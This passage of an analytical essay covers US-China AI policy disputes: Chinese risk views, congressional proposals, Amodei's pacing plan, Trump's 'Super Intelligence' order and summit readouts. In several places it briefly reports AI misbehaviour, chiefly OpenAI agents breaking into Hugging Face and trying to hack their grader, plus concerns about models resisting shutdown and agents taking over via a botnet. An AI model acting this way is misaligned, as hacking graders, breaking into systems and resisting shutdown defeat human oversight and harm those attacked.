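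Sheehan contrasts the Chinese and American stories about AI, not the two countries' levels of interest in it. Thompson headed the interview with the claim that China treats AI as "one of many important tech bets", but in the interview itself Sheehan calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". Not everyone in China follows the story he describes. In September, the drafters at TC260, the standards committee, wrote that AI was already accelerating its own development, which sounds much more like the American story.

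Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She made this argument in the firm's autumn 2026 podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If she is right, better evidence about runaway AI would not be enough to persuade China to support a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead.

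#### Safety against speed, control against speed

Channing Lee wrote in SCSP's newsletter on 29 September that Americans weigh safety against speed, debating how fast frontier models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. Lee sees the main tension in China as between speed and the Party's control over information, data and social order. Speed there includes how quickly people adopt AI, as well as how quickly laboratories improve it.

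Lee matches the two sides to parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator (the CAC) favour control. The economic planning agency and the industry ministry want speed, as do local officials, who gain by building computing centres and showing high adoption. Lee says this division is rough. The industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises the committee that wrote about models resisting shutdown. Lee also finds little sign of a lobby for restraint in the public doctrine of the Chinese military. The military made "intelligentization" a formal objective in 2019.

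The distinction is most useful for explaining what companies do. Suppose a developer has time and staff for only one more round of tests before launch. It will probably check for politically embarrassing answers, which could endanger the whole business, rather than test whether the model would resist shutdown, which no binding rule requires. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024, although Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge.

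Lee's choice of evidence skews the comparison. The essay's "clearest evidence" is the article by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, whose job is to think about control. Someone who started from TC260's framework might describe a Chinese debate much closer to the American one. Lee's stronger argument is that people who work on frontier risks in China have little institutional power.

### Does China protect only the Party?

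Samm Sacks of the think tank New America argued against this idea on 17 November 2026, in a Financial Times column that Al Bayan carried in Arabic. She says people use the idea to block new safeguards in the United States. She had already told Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

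Besides the September report on frontier risks, Sacks offers evidence about ordinary harms. A new regulation covers companion chatbots because some users might harm or kill themselves after talking to them. Many technology companies told her in the summer of 2026 that they were worried about complying, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores. Courts have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. Scholars linked to the government have proposed shifting the burden of proof from injured people to AI providers, who would have to show that they were not responsible for the harm.

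Sacks concedes that Party control is central. Rules from 2023, for example, require generative AI products for the public to uphold "core socialist values". She also says that the Party sometimes responds to public demands to keep its power. Taxi drivers in Wuhan got the leadership's attention when they protested against driverless cars from the technology company Baidu.

That concession weakens some of her examples. If officials listened to the taxi drivers because they feared unrest, they were protecting both livelihoods and the Party. A determined sceptic could explain the chatbot rules, or any other popular policy, in the same way, so this motive doesn't help an analyst predict the next policy. Whether Chinese regulators will make companies pay to reduce a danger matters more for American safety policy than their reasons. By December 2026 they had done so for companion chatbots, but not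 clearly for loss of control.

Henry Gao predicts that Beijing would not trade data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement, which counts against Sacks's view. According to World Journal, Gao reads Chen's essay as showing that the ministry clearly treats foreign AI models as a direct threat, and that it was warning Chinese technology companies as well as foreign rivals.

Xi outranks Chen and had spoken about loss of control two months before Chen's essay, so World Journal is wrong to call the essay Beijing's highest-level statement so far on the security risks of AI. If Chinese negotiators refused to share technical records after an accident that harmed both countries, that would support Gao's prediction, because sharing the records would require China to give up some of the data sovereignty that Gao says it will keep.

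The dispute predates both articles. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project warned that China's idea of safe AI differs "in fundamental ways" from the Western one, and argued that Western researchers were misreading standards that put political security first.

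Sacks and her critics can agree about most of these documents. Sacks wants to show that Chinese officials hold many views about AI, and a few good examples are enough for that. Gao is predicting which view will win in a negotiation, which depends less on the number of views than on which ministries make the final decision.

### Will Beijing clamp down on its own companies?

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an opinion article headlined "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." According to a hostile reply in Global Times, the writer argued that many Americans are reluctant to slow AI development "because they fear Chinese rivals will race ahead", but that China too will panic over AI and restrain its companies. The writer reportedly concluded that American researchers who worry that a slowdown would hand China the lead should be patient.

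Global Times called the article a work of fiction. It said that no "freak out" was happening or coming, because "that is simply not how China's governance works", and that China's rapid progress came from careful policy and support for innovation. It also warned that hawks in Washington might use the controversy to tighten restrictions on chip exports, and concluded that China should work harder on its own chips.

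The Global Times reply doesn't rebut the prediction. It cites China's "robust measures to ensure AI safety" as proof that development is not unchecked, but a government with such measures could use them against its own companies after an accident. An editorial writer is also unlikely to know what the Politburo would do in an emergency, or to be free to publish it.

There is reasonable evidence that Beijing reacts strongly when something goes wrong. Sacks writes that Chinese rules often follow incidents. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI, which worried foreign companies that depend on free Chinese models. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not cutting off access to the models but was making clear that it could.

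In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing wants both development and security and has not yet decided how to balance them. He warned in August against treating the future of open-weight models, which anybody with enough computing power can download and run, as decided. Some observers thought Xi had settled it in Shanghai by calling for openness and sharing, but the second of the four views on AI in that speech was about awareness of risk, security and control. A key regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis.

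Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models. The policy now has geopolitical value for China. Roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (models adapted from existing ones) use a Chinese base model. After such an incident, Schaefer expects China would close itself off and not share what had happened, as it did with COVID-19.

Even if the New York Times writer is right about a clampdown, the advice to be patient may not follow. Suppose a Chinese AI agent disables a province's hospital records, and the government bans the release of new open-weight agents but lets laboratories go on training them. Americans would see Chinese releases stop and might think China had slowed down, while the laboratories kept improving their models in private. If Schaefer is right about secrecy, Americans might not learn what had caused the ban. A clampdown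 would ease American fears of falling behind only if it restricted training as well as releases and outsiders could confirm it. It would also have to come before Chinese laboratories caught up, or it would be little use to Americans deciding whether to slow down in 2026.

### Errors that recur

#### Taking one outlet or office for the state

Trivium's podcast introduction says that Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down and that China Daily "went further", as if the newspaper's editorial were a stronger version of the government's answer. Lee distinguishes between the two more carefully, attributing the word "fearmongering" to the foreign ministry and the phrase "Cold War playbook" to state media.

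Reactions also differ between ministries. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 discussion, one speaker had heard conflicting accounts of the Party's reaction to Mythos from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials played it down as another cybersecurity problem of the kind they had handled for years. Someone who met only those officials could have mistakenly reported that Beijing wasn't worried.

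#### Explaining policy by culture

The Straits Times ran Lily Kuo's New York Times article on Chinese scepticism with an AI-generated summary, which says Chinese culture sees AI as "a part of nature, not a destructive force". That claim can't easily explain why Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who grew up in that culture, fear that AI will destroy or deceive people. After reading years of speeches by Chinese scientists, Logogram argues that specific anxieties vary between places but common sense about danger is widely shared.

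Chinese readers also take an interest in Western warnings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) followed Chinese coverage of four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, including "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027". The summaries it found were urgent and credible, but they often avoided discussing rivalry with the United States and Party control. Censorship seems a more likely reason for these omissions than culture. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, similarly argues that public debate is quiet because of "control, not consent".

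Explanations based on China's political system can be just as lazy. A speaker on the Sinica podcast mocked Western commentators for attributing every turn in China's COVID-19 policy to its authoritarian government. That government supposedly made the country good at lockdowns, then unable to give them up, then close to revolution. Schaefer's comparison with COVID-19 is safer because it concerns only one habit, keeping quiet about an embarrassing accident.

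Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk has offered a cultural explanation for American views of AI too. He told Thompson that people who build AI in the West are trying to create the future they read about in science fiction as children, which he called "sort of a hot take". This may describe some founders, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are wrong.

#### Relying on translation

Readers who rely on English versions can miss a warning or see one that isn't in the original. A CAC official called the risk of losing control "extreme." Chan's article keeps that word, but Global Times' English report omitted it.

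The rest of a document sometimes shows what an ambiguous word means. In 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee, called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision, which could mean supervision of safety, security or political content. A specialist interviewed by China Media Project noted that the phrase appeared in a section on public security and public safety, and therefore read it as the first direct reference in such a high-level document to AI safety, as distinct from content control. The phrase quoted alone in a news story would not have supported this reading.

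### Disputes of fact and disputes about sources

More information would settle some of these disagreements, but others would continue even if everyone had read the same papers, because analysts differ over whom to believe when speakers contradict each other.

| Question | What the dispute is about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How close are Chinese laboratories to automating their own research? | Facts | Independent tests, and figures on how much computing power goes to research |
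| Do Chinese companies test for loss of control? | Facts | Published evaluations, including those DeepSeek is said to keep private |
| Would regulators stop a company from training a dangerous model? | Facts, though nobody can know them yet | An order that halts a training run |
| Does a company's AGI goal count as China's? | How to weigh companies against the state | State funding with AGI targets attached |
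| Does Chen's essay or TC260's framework better represent Beijing? | How to weigh a minister against a standards committee | Later laws and budgets that follow one more than the other |
| Do warnings from scientists and journals show what leaders believe? | How to weigh discussion against policy | The same language in a speech by Xi or a State Council plan |

Analysts often disagree about which Chinese sources are the better guide to policy, but argue as if they disagreed about what the sources say. An admirer of TC260's framework may answer Gao by quoting another passage on runaway agents, and Gao's supporters may reply with another sentence about hostile forces. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept that both texts exist. They would make more progress by agreeing beforehand on what each reading predicts. If the framework is the better guide, the mandatory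 standard on agent safety, still in draft in September 2026, is likely to include a serious test of whether people can stop an agent. If Chen's essay is the better guide, regulators are likely to put more of their effort into data leaks, deepfakes and foreign models.

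## How the US government, Congress and AI companies responded

American officials, legislators and executives have made policy on Chinese AI without settling these disputes. Most of their arguments are about what China could do with superintelligence, and few cite statements about building it from Chinese leaders, plans or companies. They have used evidence from China more directly on chips and copying, including a founder's admission and the alleged conduct of Chinese laboratories.

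### Congress and the two races

Congress received a proposal for a national race to AGI before Chinese companies had said much about superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area of thought and surpasses the sharpest human minds, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive did not call ASI the ultimate goal until ten months later, and the Five-Year Plan mentioned general AI, in half a sentence, six months after that. The commission could have cited the Beijing city government's AGI programmes, but these fell far short of a national crash effort.

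American leaders began the original Manhattan Project largely because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Allied investigators found late in the war that Germany had not come close to building one. In its 2025 report, the commission asked Congress to set a 2030 national goal for quantum computing.

In his opening statement to the House committee on China in June 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said the United States was in two AI races with China. The first is for commercial, economic and military advantage, and Beall wanted America to win it through deregulation and faster deployment. He described the second, towards ASI, as "humanity against time and our own creation". He said this race "cannot be won – only survived" and might require a treaty. He therefore wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and thought a deal was possible if the two sides could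 verify it.

Under Beall's distinction, a legislator can support competing with China without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will be safe. But the two races use the same chips, engineers and models. If deregulation helps American companies sell better coding agents, it also gives them better tools for building the next model. As evidence for the second race, Beall cited warnings from Nobel laureates and the fears of people who build AI. These support the claim that ASI would be dangerous, but they are little evidence of whether China was trying to build it.

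At the same hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for tighter export controls. Clark (2025) argued that the existing controls had limited China's production of advanced chips, and he wanted Congress to restrict exports of some model weights too.

One written answer to the committee did rely on a Chinese statement. The respondents cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as acknowledging that chip shortages held China back and that its laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power to match American ones (U.S. Congress, 2025). They concluded that Congress should strengthen export controls. Liang had given the fourfold figure in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, but he attributed it to less efficient training and use of data, and named the chip embargo as a separate problem. The difference matters because engineers can fix inefficient training without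 more chips. His remark was also evidence about China's capacity rather than its aims.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that treated superintelligence as a danger regardless of who built it. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release. The senators defined artificial superintelligence partly by a system's potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Their bill covers weaponisation by adversaries as well as loss of control, but supporting it does not require a view on Beijing's intentions.

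### Bessent's claim that defeat would be final

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone further than most officials, saying that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment summarised Bessent's reasoning for Thompson, saying that once China had superintelligence, it could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. National security specialists call a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others a "decisive strategic advantage".

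For the argument to work, four things must be true:

1. China reaches superintelligence before the United States does.
2. The Chinese government can make the system do what it wants.
3. The system lets China disable American defences, including nuclear weapons, before the United States builds something comparable.
4. China can then stop the United States from ever recovering.

None of these steps depends on what Chinese leaders now intend. That makes the argument hard to test against China's plans and speeches, because someone who accepts it would want to stay ahead of China even if China showed no interest in superintelligence.

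Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both might prefer to slow down together but each fears slowing down alone. But he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage. He told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security "have a very hard time getting behind that idea", and he pointed to the position of a country that has invented a powerful tool it doesn't understand.

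The third step is difficult because the United States keeps part of its nuclear arsenal on submarines that hide at sea. Suppose ten are on patrol, and a superintelligent system gives China a 95% chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, China has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten, and one survivor could destroy many Chinese cities. Even at 99% per submarine, the chance that at least one survives is nearly one in ten. China could not rehearse the attack, and its leaders would have to trust a system that their own engineers might not understand. A single breakthrough that made every submarine visible at once would change this calculation. Nobody has described how such a breakthrough would work, though it can't be ruled out for a mind far beyond our own.

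A country could also dominate economically, without disarming its rivals. President Trump has said that the winner of the AI race will ultimately control the world economy, according to The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026). Economic dominance is easier to imagine than a successful first strike, but it would take longer, so the loser would have more time to catch up and be less likely to lose for good.

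*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay by the education writer Stefan Bauschard on the American argument about China, asks what a "lead" in AI means. A Chinese model might top a benchmark for a month without changing what China could do to anyone. Drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as software. The United States also has more than ten times as many data centres as China, by the estimates Bauschard cites. He also questions whether any government would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh these other factors, which is a problem for Bessent's second step.

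By Bessent's reasoning, a Chinese official who believed in a decisive strategic advantage would have just as much reason to fear an American one. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

The administration has not always acted as if losing to China would be final. In January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Officials may have thought the sales would keep China dependent on American suppliers, but selling the chips would be a large risk for people who believed that nothing else would matter if China won.

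### The distillation advisory and the size of the lead

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Because the advisory responded to alleged actions by Chinese companies, it is more firmly connected to China than most American talk of superintelligence. The accusation does not show what the companies want, since a developer might copy a better model to reach AGI or just to sell a cheaper chatbot.

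Distillation matters to the argument about superintelligence because it affects how long the American lead is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind a rival. Distillation is one form of drafting, but Chinese laboratories can also use methods that Americans have already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, read researchers' blogs or obtain stolen secrets. Ending distillation completely would therefore add only part of that seven-month difference to the American lead.

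David Sacks, who has served as Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him but argues that China keeps up only with American help. By its figures, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

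ChinaTalk thinks a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than Sacks's remark implies. If following American models saves Chinese laboratories six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories have less to learn from and the gap may hardly change. Delaying releases would not slow progress inside American laboratories, so it would do little about dangerous unreleased systems.

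Limits on computing power would slow that internal progress and reduce the lead. The loss might be modest, because each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a step up in ability takes ten times as much, a laboratory that gave up half its chips would fall behind by only about 30% of a step. These are estimates, and a Chinese breakthrough that did not rely on American work could make them wrong.

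### Amodei's plan for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought both a slowdown in AI development and a larger American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

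He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous attacks. Researchers can now study both in real systems. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

His first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, and would examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops.

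In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. An agreement among rivals to slow down could count as collusion under competition law, so the companies would need a government waiver.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, mainly China's. It has four levels, from the easiest to the hardest:

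1. a ban on AI help with biological weapons;
2. tests of powerful models before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because governments would find it so hard to verify.

#### Why he wants tighter limits on China

Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If they used up their whole lead, a less careful Chinese project might build the dangerous system first. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible to give American companies "breathing room" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

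Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, but China is only an estimated six or seven months behind. On his reasoning, American companies couldn't delay for even a year unless their lead grew first. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and penalties for unauthorised distillation. If these measures removed every advantage China gets from following the United States, ChinaTalk's estimate implies a lead of a little over a year, about the least that Amodei wants.

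Amodei also shares Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if they avoided those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard accuses him of forgetting his own warnings about uncontrollable AI when discussing China, but the passage covers both the alignment risks and the military threat. Its claim about American companies is weaker, because Amodei had just described serious misbehaviour by another American company's agents and admitted to milder incidents at his own.

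Anthropic wanted tight limits on China well before it wanted a slowdown. In an earlier statement on American AI leadership, Amodei answered the charge that state regulation would help China by saying the real risk was filling Chinese data centres with American chips. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, urged senators to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra 2025). In January 2026, Amodei compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", Bloomberg Government reported. So the restrictions in the September essay did not begin as a response to Chinese talk of superintelligence or as a condition for pacing.

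#### Does the combination work?

Amodei hopes that widening the US lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with China. But he fears that a catastrophic group of AI agents could emerge within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, the United States would reach its strongest bargaining position years after the danger arrives. The narrow agreements at the bottom of his third step could come sooner, and they depend least on Beijing accepting a permanent disadvantage.

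The New Indian Express tests the plan against a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both countries may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear betrayal. In the case closest to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it.

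In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. Evidence about accidents might therefore do more than export controls to change Chinese behaviour, but Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. A chip shortage could still make overtaking too unlikely to justify a sprint. Bessent's language weakens this deterrent, because a government that expects the loser to lose everything may sprint even when its chances are poor.

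### Altman, Musk and Trump

Other AI executives supported Amodei quickly but briefly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. An executive could agree with either reply and still oppose a treaty or new limits on China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

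Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart (High IQ!) President", and that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'* reports that in other posts that day he called fears about AI a hoax and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In Alberto's paraphrase, Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

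China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Trump may have been thinking instead of Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. Chinese leaders have more reason to welcome that opposition, because blocking a data centre in Virginia would slow only American companies, while Amodei's plan would also try to slow Chinese ones.

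Opponents of legislation made two arguments about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." David Sacks said China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, and that companies should pace themselves if they wanted to. Johnson's argument depends on how much a particular law would slow American companies. A requirement to admit evaluators might delay them very little, while a cap on computing power could delay them much more. Sacks's prediction is not an objection to a law that would make sense without China's participation.

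Amodei cited the same rival when he argued for a law instead of a ban. On 30 November he published a second essay, which proposed principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the essay. He wanted companies to assess risks before training advanced models, and the government to be able to block unsafe ones. A company that finished a powerful model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. He still opposed a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

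Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. By simple arithmetic, two 90-day waits would use up nearly all of that lead, although Chinese laboratories that follow American models might slow down too.

American AI companies are also racing each other. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence partly to set an example of good practice, and that this leads its competitors to race too. That pressure would remain even if China were no longer at the frontier.

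Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence. Responding to Amodei's first essay, Sanders said that somebody racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" and not just ease off the accelerator. On this view, a country gains nothing by winning the race, because the first to build an uncontrollable system would be the first to suffer from it. That works as a reply to Johnson if nobody can control superintelligence, but if China could, an American ban would leave the United States exposed. The sponsors would therefore need either strong evidence that control is impossible or some way to stop China as well. Their bill had not become law by early December 2026.

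### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the Trump administration renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States should use the new term because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used it at the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order making the name official. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, whose companies signed a separate voluntary accord.

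The main purpose of Trump's order was to improve the technology's image. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump's explanation was about a word he disliked. Neither his explanation nor the order mentions Chinese plans for superintelligence.

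The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws, and agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. For now, "Super Intelligence", or SI, has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including programs that sort job applications.

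That definition may be temporary. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the "transformative" abilities praised in the order's opening. It is unclear whether the assistant met the deadline, because the proposal goes to the president and does not have to be made public. Congress would have to pass any change to the law. The order does not address state AI rules, although ChinaTechNews described the deadline as part of an attempt to bring them under federal control.

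#### Two Chinese replies

China's foreign ministry responded three days before Trump signed the order, because the American readout of a state visit had already used the new term. A spokesperson said that China "respects their choice", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and added that AI was still developing and that the two sides could discuss it further as it changed. The reply politely avoided both adopting the term and arguing about it, and it does not show what Beijing thinks about superintelligence.

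The scholar Jiang Yuhao was much more critical. In the Chinese policy journal Cultural Aspect, Jiang argued that a new name would not solve three problems that limit AI's economic value. ChinaTechNews summarises them:

- **Productivity.** Companies have invested enormous sums, but the gains have stayed mostly with software developers and data centre operators.
- **Tacit knowledge.** People know how to do many things that they can't put into words, a problem known as Polanyi's paradox. Jiang thinks this keeps AI to repetitive tasks that people can spell out, such as editing documents, and out of complex physical work.
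- **Innovation.** A few large companies control the research, and they prefer to replace and monitor workers when they could build tools to help them.

Jiang proposes open-source models, public computing infrastructure and tools designed around workers. Jiang cites China's AI+ programme as an example of small firms combining free software with their knowledge of a trade.

The second point is out of date for what AI can do at a computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not following a routine anyone had written down, and AI has also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Jiang's point is stronger for factories, where a system must cope with objects and situations that no text fully describes. Jiang has a good case that "super" is the wrong word for today's technology, but all three problems concern that technology and leave open whether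 a later system could surpass people in every field.

#### One term with several meanings

Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* had to explain both the older meaning of "superintelligence" and the order's definition. The order's wording adds to the confusion. In the opening, Trump writes that advanced systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence", which suggests something beyond existing AI, but two sections later the term covers any system that already counts as AI in law. If Congress adopts a stricter definition, the same abbreviation could have different meanings in reports from 2026 and 2028.

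The White House has used the new term for America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services and will eventually be able to renew their passports. Casar and Sanders want to ban superintelligence. The two terms differ only in capitalization and spacing, so a voter who hears both on the radio could reasonably think the ban would cover the website. Officials who want to warn Congress about machines that surpass people must first explain that they don't mean the software on their own computers.

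The same problem affects evidence about American intentions. If the Energy Department announced a $10 billion "Super Intelligence programme", it could be a crash effort to build ASI, like the one the advisory commission proposed in 2024, or it could pay for weather forecasts and software that inspects power lines. An analyst in Beijing would have to look at the budget and contracts to find out, just as an American analyst has to check whether a Chinese AGI project is about general-purpose chatbots or robots.

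In English, only the capital letters and the space distinguish "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence". Chinese has neither capital letters nor spaces between words, and the natural translation of both terms is 超级智能. A Chinese newspaper that translated the American term literally would report that the US government was putting superintelligence into all its departments. The foreign ministry spokesperson avoided this in September by continuing to call the technology artificial intelligence.

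## What the two governments agreed, in each side's words

The United States and China have signed no treaty on AI. After a meeting, each government publishes its own readout, and officials add details when they talk to reporters. Where the two readouts match almost word for word, officials probably negotiated the wording. When only one side reports an agreement, the evidence for it is weaker, because the other side may not accept it or may have had reasons for leaving it out.

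### Before the Washington summit

Government talks on AI risk began in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House security staff took part, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words, and the commitment is unusually clear because it covers a single kind of decision. It also required little of either country, since neither had said that it wanted a machine to launch its missiles, and it gave neither a way to inspect the other's command system.

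Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the two countries' technology rivalry, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The readouts also omitted the main decision, an agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced it four days after the visit ended, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments' concern at that point was misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

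### Two lists from Washington

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published the American account as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), most of which also appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

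| Subject | White House fact sheet | China's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The two leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |
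| Military crisis communication | No mention | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |
| Human control, AI that surpasses people, or slower development | No mention | No mention |

Elsewhere in the lists, both governments used the same words to say that no country or institution can be allowed to impose tolls on international waterways. But the White House wrote that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while China's foreign ministry wrote that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The drafters seem to have used common language where they had it and their own wording elsewhere. By that standard, the two governments did agree on a dialogue and a channel.

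The two governments probably didn't agree on the name. China's English list is timestamped almost seven hours after the White House's, so its drafters could have read the American claim before publishing, and they still wrote "AI". In a polite reply about the term that day, reported by Xinhua, the foreign ministry said the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed, which would be odd if Xi had already accepted the term.

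#### What each side added

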